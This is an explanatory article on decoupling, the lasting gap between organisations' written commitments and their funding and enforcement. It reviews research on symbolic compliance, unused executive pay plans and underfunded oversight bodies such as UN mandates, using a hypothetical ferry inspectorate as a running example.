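# Decoupling of Written Commitments from Funding and Enforcement in Multi-Party Oversight Bodies

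## What decoupling means and which bodies it concerns

Decoupling is a lasting gap between what an organisation formally commits to and what it does. The term comes from the sociology of organisations, where Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, made it part of a theory of why organisations adopt formal rules and offices that have little to do with their daily work. For example, a ministry may have an anti-corruption code that no official has ever applied. Such gaps also appear in bodies that several governments, firms or political parties run together to monitor conduct, often their own. The safety pledges that AI developers publish raise a similar question about whether the developers follow them.

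Decoupling is related to legitimacy and symbolic compliance. Legitimacy is the belief among outsiders and members that an organisation is proper and deserves support. Thaler and colleagues (2026) describe it as the way organisations gain backing and secure the resources they need to survive. Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible signs of obedience to a rule, such as a policy, an office or a report, without the conduct the rule is meant to produce. These signs can earn legitimacy even when the conduct is missing, and they usually require fewer resources. Decoupling can also occur without symbolic compliance, when an organisation leaves a rule unused and says nothing about it.

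### The policy-practice gap and the means-ends gap

Suppose a restaurant has a written rule that kitchen staff must clean every work surface each hour and sign a sheet. If the staff sign the sheet but leave the surfaces dirty, the kitchen has a policy-practice gap, because nobody carries out the written rule. If they do clean every hour but customers still fall ill because the refrigerator is too warm, the kitchen has a means-ends gap, because the staff follow the rule but it does not serve its purpose.

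Bromley and Powell (2012) drew this distinction in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. They argued that researchers had looked so hard for policy-practice gaps that they overlooked the means-ends gap, which Bromley and Powell thought was more common and more consequential. Both gaps can occur in a single practice, such as strategic planning. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area about their planning. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first. Some had become fervent believers in planning, while others struggled or failed to put their plans into practice. A charity that follows its plan exactly may still have a means-ends gap if the plan doesn't help it do more for the people it serves.

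Researchers differ on what counts as an "end". Bromley and colleagues give recycling as an example of the means-ends gap because a company can recycle diligently without advancing its main business, which implies that the end is the organisation's core goal. Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, takes the end to be the goal that the rule's designers had in mind, so a recycling scheme that cuts waste would not count as a gap. Wijen's version suits oversight better, since the point of a safety inspection is to make something safer.

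Bromley and Powell also argued that as managerial thinking spreads and outsiders ask for more accountability and transparency, organisations come under pressure to bring their practice into line with their policies. Organisations then carry out more of their rules, including rules whose link to any result is unclear, and the means-ends gap grows. Bromley and Powell listed three drawbacks of trying to monitor such activities: internal structures become more complicated, reform never ends, and resources move away from core goals. With audits, for example, a company can set up an audit committee, hire internal auditors and complete the audits while this work remains separate from its other activities.

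Wijen describes a mechanism in voluntary sustainability standards, the schemes behind labels on timber, fish and coffee. He calls a field opaque when observers have trouble seeing what members do, connecting it to outcomes and measuring the results. Overseers in an opaque field worry about cheating, so they write concrete, uniform rules, attach strong incentives and circulate "best practices". These measures improve compliance, but uniform rules fit badly where many causes interact and local conditions differ, and they leave members little room to adapt. In the restaurant example, an inspector who suspects the staff of lying will demand hourly photographs of the surfaces, and the staff will concentrate on the photographs while the refrigerator goes unchecked.

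The research cited here for the historical claim does not measure how common the policy-practice gap or the means-ends gap was before and after scrutiny increased. Bromley and Powell reached the claim by reviewing and criticising earlier research. Wijen's paper is conceptual, and of the studies of sustainability standards he cites, some found a positive effect, some a modest one, and some none or a negative one. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) reviewed 60 articles and drew the sequence as a diagram, with monitoring and control moving organisations from the policy-practice gap to the means-ends gap. It gives real cases of the means-ends gap, including a research consortium that missed its goal after its partners had put substantial resources into it. Growth in the number of articles on the means-ends gap could reflect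 scholars' interests as easily as a change in organisations. The claim also gives no reason to expect the policy-practice gap to close where no outsider presses an organisation to carry out its rules.

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, replied to Wijen that a means-ends gap is plain ineffectiveness, not decoupling. They argue that in the tradition Meyer and Rowan drew on, people revise their ends as they discover what means they have, so there is no fixed end from which means could be decoupled. They also distinguish the two gaps on practical grounds. An organisation with a policy-practice gap has a legitimacy problem and faces sanctions once its audience stops trusting it and starts checking, whereas one with a means-ends gap has a technical problem and needs better methods. They seem right about the remedies, which is a good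 reason to specify each time which gap is meant. When members of an oversight body withhold money or decisions, they primarily open a gap between policy and practice.

Haack and Schoeneborn add that such gaps can be temporary. When a firm publicly promises to do better, its critics can hold it to that promise, and practice may catch up. This is why the definition of decoupling includes the word "lasting". An inspectorate that has filled half its posts in its first year is late, but it is too early to call it decoupled.

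### Bodies run by the parties they watch

A multi-party oversight body is a body that several states, firms, political parties or other groups set up, staff or fund together to watch conduct, often their own. It comes in four main kinds:

- Intergovernmental bodies have states as members, as does the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.
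- Bipartisan bodies share out their seats between rival political parties; on the US Federal Election Commission, no party may hold more than three of the six.
- In an industry-run body the firms of one trade write a code for themselves and decide how to check it, as chemical companies did with their Responsible Care programme.
- Mixed bodies bring firms together with campaign groups, governments or both, and the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for timber, is a familiar case.

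Wijen says his argument applies to both industry-run and mixed standards, provided that joining is voluntary. It does not cover treaty bodies or bipartisan commissions, and the articles that Jabbouri and colleagues review mostly concern firms, charities, schools and public agencies. Applying the idea of decoupling to bodies that answer to several parties is therefore an inference, and it should take account of the differences between these settings.

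In a single organisation, one board adopts the policy, sets the budget and can discipline staff who ignore it. Outside inspectors may also press for compliance. Even then, practice can fall short of the policy. Dutch regulation obliges healthcare organisations to run management systems for patient safety, but de Bree and Stoopendaal (2018) report that hospitals have not always implemented risk control sufficiently. Their article opens with the organisations offering to check themselves and telling the inspectorate, "if there is a problem, dear inspectors, we will call you."

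In a multi-party oversight body, the parties that write the duty often also vote on the budget, choose the inspectors and face the inspection. Each has some reason to want the others watched closely and itself watched less. No higher authority can make them raise the budget. A member can also weaken the body without breaking any rules, because voting for a smaller budget or objecting to a nominee is ordinarily within its rights. A gap between the written commitment and its funding and enforcement can therefore open through a series of lawful decisions, none of which looks like a breach of the commitment.

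### The written duty, the resourcing and the enforcement

A commitment can be divided into three layers. The written duty is the text setting out who must do what, and by when. Resourcing is the money, staff, computing power and access that the members give to those who must carry out or check the commitment. Enforcement is finding breaches and attaching consequences to them.

In a hypothetical case, nine coastal states that each own a ferry line set up a shared ferry inspectorate. Its charter requires inspectors to examine all 600 ferries every year and report every dangerous fault, and allows them to board any vessel without notice. The nine transport ministries then fund only two inspectors. They also keep a clause requiring the inspectorate to send its findings only to the state that owns the ferry. The inspectorate cannot publish its findings, fine anyone or hold a ship in port.

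Suppose one inspection takes an inspector two days and a working year has 220 days. Each inspector can inspect 110 ferries a year, so the two together can inspect 220, a little over a third of the fleet. The written duty is sound, but the ministries have paid for only 440 of the 1,200 inspector-days a year needed to meet the charter's target.

The enforcement also fails, for a separate reason. If the ministries hired four more inspectors, the staff could examine every ferry. They would find more faults and send more confidential letters, but owners could still ignore the letters without penalty. If the ministries instead allowed publication without hiring anyone, passengers would learn about 220 ferries but not the other 380. The two layers overlap because half of enforcement is finding breaches, which takes staff. The other half is attaching consequences, which takes legal powers that cost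 very little money. A body can therefore be well funded but lack these powers, or have them but lack the staff to use them.

A means-ends gap could remain even if both layers were fully repaired. If the inspectors examine lifeboats and engines but ferries sink because crews overload them, the nine states will have an expensive inspectorate and complete compliance without reducing drownings.

### Four things that look like decoupling

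Several histories could explain why the inspectors reached only a third of the ferries, including the one an outsider might infer, that the nine states never meant to keep their commitment.

The states may have been unable to do better. Bromley and colleagues name a lack of "will or capacity" as the cause of a policy-practice gap, so their definition of decoupling includes incapacity. That is a fair description of what an observer finds, but it groups together cases that call for opposite responses, since money and training can fix incapacity but not unwillingness. To distinguish the two, an observer can check what the members could have afforded and what they did when offered help. Four more inspectors at, say, 80,000 euros each would cost each state about 36,000 euros a year, and a state that owns a ferry line can't plausibly claim that it lacks the money. If the region has no trained ship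 surveyors to hire, the claim of incapacity is much stronger. If capacity was the obstacle, inspections should rise when money does arrive.

Unwillingness does not require a plan to deceive, either. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, decoupling was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged without a plan. Nine ministries that each expected another to propose the larger budget would have ended up with two inspectors without intending to. That still counts as decoupling, because the definition depends on the gap and not on the motive. Distinguishing muddle from bad faith requires minutes, drafts and interviews,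 since the inspection figures would look the same in both cases.

The states may have promised little in the first place. If the charter had obliged them to "endeavour to inspect ferries as resources permit", two inspectors would satisfy it. The states would be in full compliance, and the fault would lie in the written duty. One can usually tell by checking whether the text contains a number, a deadline and a named party who must act, and whether the drafters struck out stronger wording. A harder case arises when the text is strong but the people who wrote it privately expected nobody to act on it. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) points out that decoupling theory normally assumes that policymakers mean what they say, and questions that assumption. If rule-writers want only a ceremony, a member that performs it has given them what they wanted.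 It still seems better to judge such a case by the text, because passengers and voters read the text and gave the body its legitimacy on that basis.

A third possibility is that the members changed the promise openly. For example, the nine states might vote in public to move from yearly inspections to one every three years, and publish the new charter with their reasons. Two inspectors could then meet the target of 200 ferries a year. The commitment would be weaker, and some may object to that, but the states would be doing what they now say they will do. A reviewer can distinguish this from decoupling by comparing dated versions of the charter. A revision made before the deadline changes the commitment, but one made after two years of missed targets still leaves a gap for those years. The reviewer can also check whether members keep quoting the old promise in speeches after dropping it from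 the charter. The same checks apply to AI developers' pledges, which the companies can usually rewrite on their own.

Finally, the inspectors may be doing far more than outsiders can see. Wijen's account of opacity applies here, because in an opaque field it is hard to establish whether members comply at all. An inspectorate that cannot publish looks idle however hard its staff work, and its silence is evidence of inaction only where action would have left a visible trace. Better evidence would come from an auditor who may read the confidential letters, or from records the inspectorate does not control, such as travel claims, shipyard repair orders or accident records. An annual report proves little either way, since symbolic compliance would produce one too. Members who imposed the secrecy themselves have made it impossible for outsiders to clear them of inaction, but they can also lift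 it.

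## Why organisations adopt commitments they do not carry out

An organisation can gain support by adopting a rule and then lose that support by trying to apply the rule strictly. Meyer and Rowan built their theory of decoupling on these two observations in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Earlier sociologists, following Max Weber, had argued that departments, job descriptions and written procedures spread because they helped organisations coordinate complicated work better than their rivals. But researchers who went inside organisations kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody implemented and inspections too vague to coordinate anything. If formal structure often fails to coordinate the work, coordination can't be the whole reason it exists.

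### How a rule brings support

Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many structures because other people expect to see them. Ideas about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme, come from laws, professional training, public opinion and the courts' definitions of negligence. They called these ideas myths, meaning that people take them for granted as the right means to some end without checking whether they work, not that the ideas are false.

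A company needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. If a plan fails, a firm that commissioned economic forecasts can show investors that its managers decided prudently, even if nobody read the forecasts.

Proposition 3 of the article states that organisations that build socially approved elements into their formal structure increase their legitimacy, resources and chances of survival. These gains do not depend on how well the organisations do their work. Governments continue to fund schools and hospitals almost automatically, regardless of whether pupils learn or patients recover. A large defence contractor may be paid for following agreed procedures even if the product is ineffective.

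Approval of this kind matters most when outsiders have trouble judging the product. Meyer and Rowan observe that customers and governments can inspect each car that leaves a factory but can't as easily discredit a high school graduate. An oversight body is more like the school than the car factory, because its job is to prevent harm. Nobody can count the accidents that the ferry inspectorate in the earlier example prevented, so it has to rely heavily on its charter, staff list and annual report to show that it deserves support.

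Organisations also help write the expectations they later meet. Car makers, for example, try to influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car and the courts' rules on when a manufacturer is liable. The members of a multi-party oversight body do this openly, since they draft the charter themselves.

### Why the rule and the work come apart

Approved rules are general, but the work they govern varies from case to case. A bus company must serve its required routes even if few passengers want them, and a government curriculum may not suit the children in a particular classroom. Rules can also contradict one another because they come from different parts of society. For example, several levels of government and the individual teacher may all claim the right to decide what a school teaches.

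Meyer and Rowan considered four ways out of such conflicts and found a drawback in each. An organisation could refuse the rule, but it would lose the support that comes with it and might have trouble proving its efficiency by other means. It could follow the rule to the letter and cut off its outside dealings, but members and clients would lose patience with its failure to get things done. It could admit that its rules don't fit its work, but that would destroy the legitimacy the rules bring. Or it could promise reform, but that would concede that its present structure is improper.

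Strict enforcement does not help either. An organisation that inspects its own work closely and compares the results with its rules "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". This leads to Proposition 4, that organisations separate the elements of their structure from their activities and from each other because attempts at control produce conflict and a loss of legitimacy. The rule stays in force while staff adapt their work to circumstances, and nobody compares the two.

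The argument depends on a conflict. Where following a rule has no drawbacks, or helps people do their jobs, Proposition 4 gives no reason to expect a gap between policy and practice. An observer looking for gaps should therefore start with promises that would slow the work, embarrass a member or cost a lot of money.

### The devices that keep them apart

Meyer and Rowan list practices that protect a structure from close comparison with the work. Their examples come mostly from hospitals and schools, but the ferry inspectorate could use every one of them:

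- Vague goals. Organisations state aims that they can hardly fail to meet, or put categories in place of results, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". The inspectorate might report how many vessels its staff attended and leave out how many dangerous faults the owners repaired.
- Missing outcome data. Hospitals try to ignore cure rates, and public services avoid figures on their effectiveness. The nine ministries might never ask for a count of drownings by ferry line.
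- Ceremonial inspection, which continues as a ritual with little chance of finding anything. An inspector who gives a month's notice and stays for lunch has still carried out a visit.
- Delegation to professionals. Managers hand work to people whose training vouches for them and don't look at what they do, as when a ministry accepts any certificate with a licensed surveyor's signature on it.
- Informal coordination. Staff sort out among themselves the contradictions that the formal rules would create, and their colleagues value people who get along. An inspector who finds a cracked lifeboat mount might telephone the ship's engineer and never write the report.

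These practices also reduce disputes, because supporters who want incompatible things can all back the same organisation without having to confront the contradiction. This has considerable appeal for a body whose members disagree about how much inspection they want.

Such an organisation still runs in an orderly way. Meyer and Rowan explain this by a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job properly. People sustain this assumption by avoiding situations that would reveal a failure, being discreet about the failures they know of, and overlooking anomalies. Meyer and Rowan take these habits from Erving Goffman, a sociologist who studied how people save face. Public displays of morale and satisfaction also help sustain the assumption, and Meyer and Rowan predict more of them in organisations that depend more on approved structures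 (Proposition 5).

Inspection threatens this arrangement, because checking on people implies that they may be incompetent or dishonest. Proposition 6 therefore predicts that organisations will try to minimise inspection by their own managers and by outsiders. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments often cooperate by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value, which gives them a steadier relationship with the organisation than inspection would.

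Outsiders who evaluate a programme may have motives other than learning its results. Meyer and Rowan noticed that the US federal government usually evaluated social programmes it only partly controlled, not the ones wholly under its own authority. They thought it did so partly to undercut the state, local and private authorities running those programmes. A member of an oversight body could similarly press for a review of a rival's compliance but never propose a review of its own compliance.

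### Why nobody has to deceive anyone

In this account, an organisation can fail to carry out its commitments without anyone lying. Leaders adopt a rule because a proper organisation is expected to have one. Staff do what they need to do to get through the day's work, and colleagues and funders do not check, out of courtesy or habit. All of them may sincerely believe the rule is working. Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent", because people who publicly commit themselves to an organisation also work behind the scenes to make things turn out well. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society badly. Protection from scrutiny can make an organisation ineffective, but good faith among its members may make it more effective over the long run.

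Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, read the same theory as describing more deliberate behaviour. They describe decoupling in its original sense as a "conscious disconnect" and say that organisations which decouple must avoid close inspection or face exposure as frauds. The 1977 text better fits the gentler reading, in which members may not have noticed the gap between commitment and practice. On both readings, decoupled organisations will resist inspection even if their staff are honest, so resistance is poor evidence of bad faith. The difference matters once somebody reveals the gap, because members who had never noticed it may close it willingly, whereas members who opened it on purpose will probably need pressure.

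The 1977 article supports its propositions with familiar examples from American schools, hospitals and large firms rather than a systematic test. It closes with ideas for research, including an experiment on whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections. The theory explains why decoupling might happen, but researchers still had to find out how often it does and which organisations do it.

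### Talk for one audience and action for another

In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson treated talk, decisions and actions as separate things that an organisation can offer to the people around it. An organisation whose supporters want opposite things can't act in a way that pleases them all, but it can satisfy some with what it says, others with what it decides and the rest with what it does. Brunsson called this organised hypocrisy.

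Meyer and Rowan describe rules and practices that have become disconnected. Brunsson argues that they remain connected, but inversely, because talk in one direction compensates for action in the other and so makes the matching action less likely. Suppose ministers sign a charter that promises a yearly inspection of every ferry. The promise satisfies passengers, which makes it easier for the ministers to give the ferry lines the small inspection budget they want. Had the ministers promised nothing, angry passengers might have forced them to hire more inspectors.

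If Brunsson is right, an unusually firm promise is weak evidence that action will follow, and may be a substitute for it. This is hard to test, because a researcher would need to know what the organisation would have done without the promise. Nor does it require any individual to be a hypocrite, since the official who writes the speech and the official who sets the budget may work in different offices and both be sincere.

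Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied commitments that organisations make in response to a legal duty. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she started from American civil rights law, which forbade employers to discriminate but left unclear what they had to do to comply. Employers needed to show good faith, so they set up equal opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules. Personnel specialists spread these structures from one employer to the next until they looked like what compliance ordinarily meant.

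*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) examined a sample of just over a thousand federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly treated the presence of structures such as a compliance office as a sign that the employer had complied with the law, often without examining whether the structures worked. Employers had in effect helped to write the standard by which the courts judged them. Once a court accepts the office as compliance, an employer has less reason to make it effective.

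Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, cite earlier research by Edelman and colleagues on a small liberal arts college whose affirmative action officer issued policy statements that met the legal requirements while preserving discretion over hiring and promotion. Such formal structures can still change practice later. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that in Edelman's 1992 study, equal employment laws led organisations to change their structure and then their practice, even though the organisations had a large say in what counted as compliance.

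### Incentive plans that paid nothing

These ideas are hard to test across many organisations because outsiders rarely see both the promise and the practice. Executive pay in large American companies is an exception, since companies must describe it to their shareholders. In the 1980s many investors complained that chief executives were not accountable to them. One popular remedy was the long-term incentive plan, under which an executive receives shares or cash only if the company meets stated performance goals over three to six years. Adopting such a plan only creates a framework for paying, and none of the executive's pay is at risk under it until the board makes a grant.

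Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, studied 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades. A substantial number adopted a long-term incentive plan for their chief executive and then made little or no use of it. This was more common in companies with powerful chief executives and in those that had performed poorly. Poor performance may matter because a struggling company has the greatest need to reassure investors, while its chief executive has the most to lose from pay that depends on results.

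Companies that adopted plans early were more likely to use them in earnest, whereas later adopters seemed to be seeking legitimacy. This pattern fits Meyer and Rowan's theory that once every respectable company has a plan, a company gains by having one whether or not it uses it.

*The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) examined what companies gained by adopting executive pay plans. It used data on 408 large and medium-sized US companies from 1982 to 1992 and identified 197 new plans adopted from 1985 to 1991. It classed a plan as symbolic if the company announced no grants under it, and 102 of the 197 plans were symbolic. The grants that companies did make averaged 26 per cent of the executive's total pay and ranged from 2 to 93 per cent.

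To measure how investors reacted, Westphal and Zajac compared the return on each company's shares around the date it mailed the announcement to shareholders with the return on a portfolio of companies with similar market risk. The difference, called the excess return, is how much more the shares gained than one would expect. The table gives the average excess return for the mailing day and the day before it, separately for announcements that presented the plan as a way to align the executive's interests with those of shareholders and for announcements that did not.

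| Type of announcement | Company made grants | Company made no grants |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 1.85% | 2.13% |
| Aligned executive's and shareholders' interests | 2.15% | 2.83% |
| Gave no such explanation | 1.44% | 1.37% |

Investors rewarded companies that made no grants under their plans about as well as those that did. How a company explained its plan made more difference than whether it made grants, even though Westphal and Zajac had found in earlier work that plans with this explanation did not differ financially from plans without it. The gain also lasted, with companies that made no grants still showing an average excess return of about 2 per cent over a window running to roughly a year after the announcement.

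Companies typically announced a plan and its first grants in the same document, so a careful reader could see when there were no grants. Westphal and Zajac do not conclude that investors were irrational, since in their account an investor could not know that a plan with no initial grants would never have any, and also had to guess how the rest of the market would respond. The market reaction was positive both in companies with high institutional ownership and in those with low, so large professional investors seem to have been no harder to satisfy. However, a 1992 study by Gaver, Gaver and Battistel, which Westphal and Zajac cite, found no significant reaction to plan adoption, possibly because its sample included smaller companies.

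The plans also seem to have protected chief executives from other reforms. Many investors wanted companies to stop letting chief executives chair the boards that supervised them, and to appoint more outside directors. Companies that had adopted a plan in the previous three years without making grants under it were less likely to do either. Westphal and Zajac report a coefficient of −0.825 on the log odds of separating the two posts, so these companies' estimated odds of doing so in a given year were about 44 per cent of those for companies with no new plan. An unused rule may therefore do more harm than no rule if it leads outsiders to stop asking for changes that are harder to fake.

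A powerful chief executive might produce this result without any change of mind among investors, by leaving a pay plan unused and also blocking the appointment of a separate chair. Westphal and Zajac tried to allow for this by controlling for the board's earlier strength, using measures such as the proportion of directors who joined after the chief executive, and the pattern remained. Companies that did make grants also reformed their boards less. This favours their explanation that a plan, used or unused, reduced the pressure on a company, though this kind of study can't rule out every difference between the companies.

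These studies are also relevant to multi-party oversight bodies. A pay plan is supposed to restrain the chief executive, who often influences the board that decides whether to apply it. Members of an oversight body are in a similar position when the body is supposed to restrain them and they vote on its budget.

### Share repurchases and learning by example

Westphal and Zajac (2001) studied share repurchase programmes, in which a company announces that it will buy back some of its own shares. The programme states how many shares the company may buy but not exactly when, and managers can then buy a small fraction of them or none. Investors like the announcements, partly because executives can't use cash paid to shareholders to enlarge the company. Executives may prefer to leave a programme unused for the same reason.

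The study covered large US corporations over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and measured decoupling by how much of its programme a company left unimplemented. As with the pay plans, decoupling was more likely where top executives had power over the board. It was also more likely where powerful people knew from experience or social ties that decoupling was possible. Westphal and Zajac were interested in what executives learn from their own company's past and from sitting on other companies' boards, including lessons from one kind of policy that they apply to another. If decoupling spreads in this way, a state that sees another member of an oversight body withhold money without penalty may learn that it can do the same.

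A repurchase programme is a weaker promise than most charters, so it supports only limited conclusions. It permits managers to buy shares, but they may have good reasons not to if the share price rises or the company needs the cash. According to *Stock Repurchases And False Signals*, a firm acts illegally if it intentionally announces a larger repurchase than it expects to make, although it has a motive to do so because the share price usually rises after an announcement. Figures on completed purchases can't show whether a given company had good reasons to buy less or deliberately overstated its plans.

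Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) describes research in which Zajac and Westphal found that the market's reaction to repurchase announcements turned from negative to positive in the mid-1980s, at the same time as shared beliefs about good corporate practice changed. Much else changed in financial markets in those years, so the timing doesn't prove that the new beliefs caused the new reaction. But the finding is consistent with Meyer and Rowan's claim that approval depends on what people currently think a proper organisation does.

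### When the ceremony becomes real

A rule that exists for show may come to govern practice, a process sociologists call recoupling. This is hard to explain if decoupling is a stable solution, as Meyer and Rowan described it. Two studies published in 2010 each traced recoupling within a single organisation.

Tim Hallett observed an urban elementary school in the United States for *The Myth Incarnate*. The school had officially accepted accountability, but its teachers still ran their classrooms largely as they saw fit, much as Meyer and Rowan would have expected. A new principal then monitored the teachers closely and tried to bring their work into line with the policy. Teachers lost their sense of what was expected of them, which Hallett called epistemic distress, and the school fell into open conflict.

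Someone with authority over the staff only had to decide to apply the policy; its text did not have to change. The turmoil also supports part of the older theory, because the gap between policy and practice had protected arrangements that the teachers valued, and closing it was painful.

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal, rule-based method of allocating its budget. Its long-serving managers nevertheless kept dividing the money at their own discretion. To appear to follow the method, the agency hired staff with the training to produce the required documents. These newcomers believed in the method, and as their numbers and influence grew, the agency gradually came to follow it in practice.

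In both organisations, the people who wanted the rule applied had power. The principal had it from her first day, and the agency's new staff gained it gradually. Specialists who remain few and junior might produce documents for years without changing any decision. Interviews with AI ethics staff, discussed later, bear on how often that happens at AI companies. In a body of several states, staff may also find it harder to gain power in the way Tilcsik describes, because an inspector can rise through the inspectorate but not normally into the finance ministry that sets its budget.

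Single cases can show that recoupling happens but not how common it is. The pay study is less encouraging. Westphal and Zajac checked for grants from the year of each plan's adoption to the end of their study, and found that every company that made any began doing so at the start. The other 102 plans remained unused throughout the period. One difference may be that a pay plan needs no staff of its own. The agency's budget method brought in people who believed in it and were there every day, whereas an unused incentive plan could have nobody to argue for it.

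### Practice without a written commitment

Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, examines organisations that do more than they promise, whereas the research above starts from the reverse case. He points out that the usual theory depends on outsiders being unable to see what an organisation does. Many practices have become visible, so an organisation gains little by announcing a policy that anyone can see it break. It may prefer to follow the practice without a formal policy, because outsiders then expect less and it stays free to change or abandon the practice later.

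Desai tested the idea on a nationwide panel of law enforcement agencies and their policies on community policing, in which officers work with residents on local problems. He predicted that agencies that used community policing more would be more likely to have a formal policy for it, and that this link would be weaker where competing outside pressures gave agencies more need for flexibility. The data supported both predictions, but not the further idea that powerful outsiders could push agencies to adopt policies more readily as the practice became more common.

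Desai attributes the statistical pattern to a wish to stay flexible, but other motives could produce it. A police chief, for example, might not bother to write down what every officer already does. Still, the finding suggests that organisations decide what to promise in writing partly by how easily others can check it. If they promise more where conduct is hard to observe, their published commitments will be concentrated in the areas where outsiders are least able to tell whether anyone keeps them.

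## How member contributions keep oversight bodies short of money

Members who don't want to oppose a popular duty in public can vote for it and then vote for a budget too small to carry it out. The legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas gives an American example in *Funding Global Governance* (2021). Sceptics of federal environmental laws were reluctant to speak against them because the public liked environmental protection, but they felt much safer weakening the laws through the budget. As a result, the Environmental Protection Agency consistently received far less money than it needed to carry them out.

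International bodies have two main sources of income. Assessed contributions are dues that members owe under an agreed scale, and voluntary contributions are gifts that each member may give, withhold or restrict. Goetz and Patz, in *Resourcing International Organizations*, describe the mismatch between what members ask a body to do and what they pay for as a recurring concern. They argue that the source of the money, its conditions, its predictability and its timing matter as well as the total.

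Members can leave a mandate short of money by adding tasks without adding funds, freezing the budget while the work grows, paying their dues late or not at all, or giving money only for projects they choose.

### What each member gains by paying

Suppose an inspectorate has twenty members, and every $1 million it spends on inspection produces $3 million in benefits, split equally so that each member gets $0.15 million. The table shows how one member fares under three arrangements, before counting any cost of being inspected.

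| What the member does | Pays | Gains | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the whole $1m alone | $1.00m | $0.15m | −$0.85m |
| Pays equal dues along with everyone else | $0.05m | $0.15m | +$0.10m |
| Skips its dues while the other 19 pay | nothing | $0.1425m | +$0.1425m |

If contributions are voluntary, nobody gives, although the twenty members together would gain $2 million. This is free riding, in which each member waits for others to pay for something that benefits all of them. In general, if a dollar of inspection produces *b* dollars of benefit shared equally among *n* members, a lone giver comes out ahead only when *b* is larger than *n*. Equal dues solve the free riding because when one member pays, all the others do too, so each comes out ahead whenever *b* is larger than 1.

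This solution works only if members pay their dues, and dues that nobody can collect are little different from voluntary contributions. Once the others have paid, a member that keeps its $0.05 million loses only $0.0075 million in benefits, so it is $0.0425 million better off.

Inspection may also harm a member by forcing repairs, embarrassing it or exposing its secrets. All twenty members vote for the dues if each expects closer inspection to do it less than $0.10 million of harm. If each expects $0.12 million of harm, all twenty vote against, and no funding formula will change their minds. They aren't free riding, because none of them wants the others to pay either. Refusing is right from their own point of view, since the total harm of $2.4 million exceeds the $2 million they would gain. People who have no vote, such as passengers, patients or neighbours, might gain far more than $2 million.

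The voting rule matters when inspection would harm some members more than others. If one member has a lot to hide and the other nineteen have nothing to fear, a majority vote will pass the budget, but a consensus rule lets that one member block it. The member doesn't have to give its real reason, because its delegate can make the same argument for saving money as a delegate who sincerely wants to.

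### Tasks added within existing resources

Members of the United Nations (UN) sometimes give it mandates, which are requests or instructions usually made in resolutions, without paying for the work. More than 15 per cent of the General Assembly's resolutions in 2024 ordered new activities "within existing resources", and such resolutions were over four times as common as in 2000. These figures come from the *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review*, which the UN Secretariat, the permanent staff who carry out members' decisions, issued in July 2025 as part of the UN80 reform programme.

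The phrase means that staff must do the new task with the money they already have. If the nine ministries in the ferry example also order their two inspectors to check harbours, and this takes a quarter of the inspectors' time, they can examine 165 ferries a year instead of 220. The charter still requires all 600 inspections, and no minister has voted to cut them.

A frozen budget also leaves an oversight body short of money, even when members give it no new tasks. The UN's regular budget, which pays for its core work, has been largely stagnant since 2020. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, a budget that stays the same for five years loses about 14 per cent of its purchasing power. Members have cut more recent budgets outright. According to *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, they approved $270 million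 less for 2026 than for 2025 and cut almost 19 per cent of staff posts.

Members have known about this since at least 2006, when a report by the Secretary-General listed the gap between mandates and resources as one of four main problems. The Secretariat concedes that the review that followed solved none of them. In 2025 it advised members to stop ordering new tasks without supplying the money or explicitly cutting other work.

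The figures are limited evidence about oversight. The Secretariat has an interest in larger budgets, and a count of resolutions doesn't measure how much work each one requires. The review also covers all UN work, from statistics to peacekeeping, so it can't show whether members treat inspection and monitoring worse than other work. It does show that members often order work and refuse extra money for it in the same document, which is hard to attribute to a misunderstanding between two committees.

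Members have begun to respond. Inter Press Service's *UN80* (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on reviewing mandates by 168 votes to four. *The UK will press for practical reforms that improve the UN's effectiveness* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office), Britain's statement to the Assembly's budget committee that October, says one of the resolution's principles is that new proposals should come with early cost estimates. Such estimates make it harder for members to claim they did not know what a proposal would cost, but do not oblige them to fund it.

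### Dues that arrive late or never

Even a mandate with an adequate budget can run out of cash if members don't pay their dues. The UN can't borrow from banks, so it slows its spending until money comes in. Massoud (2026) reports in *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'* that by the end of 2025 members had paid 76.7 per cent of that year's dues, and that unpaid dues had reached a record $1.56 billion. The United States owed roughly 95 per cent of this.

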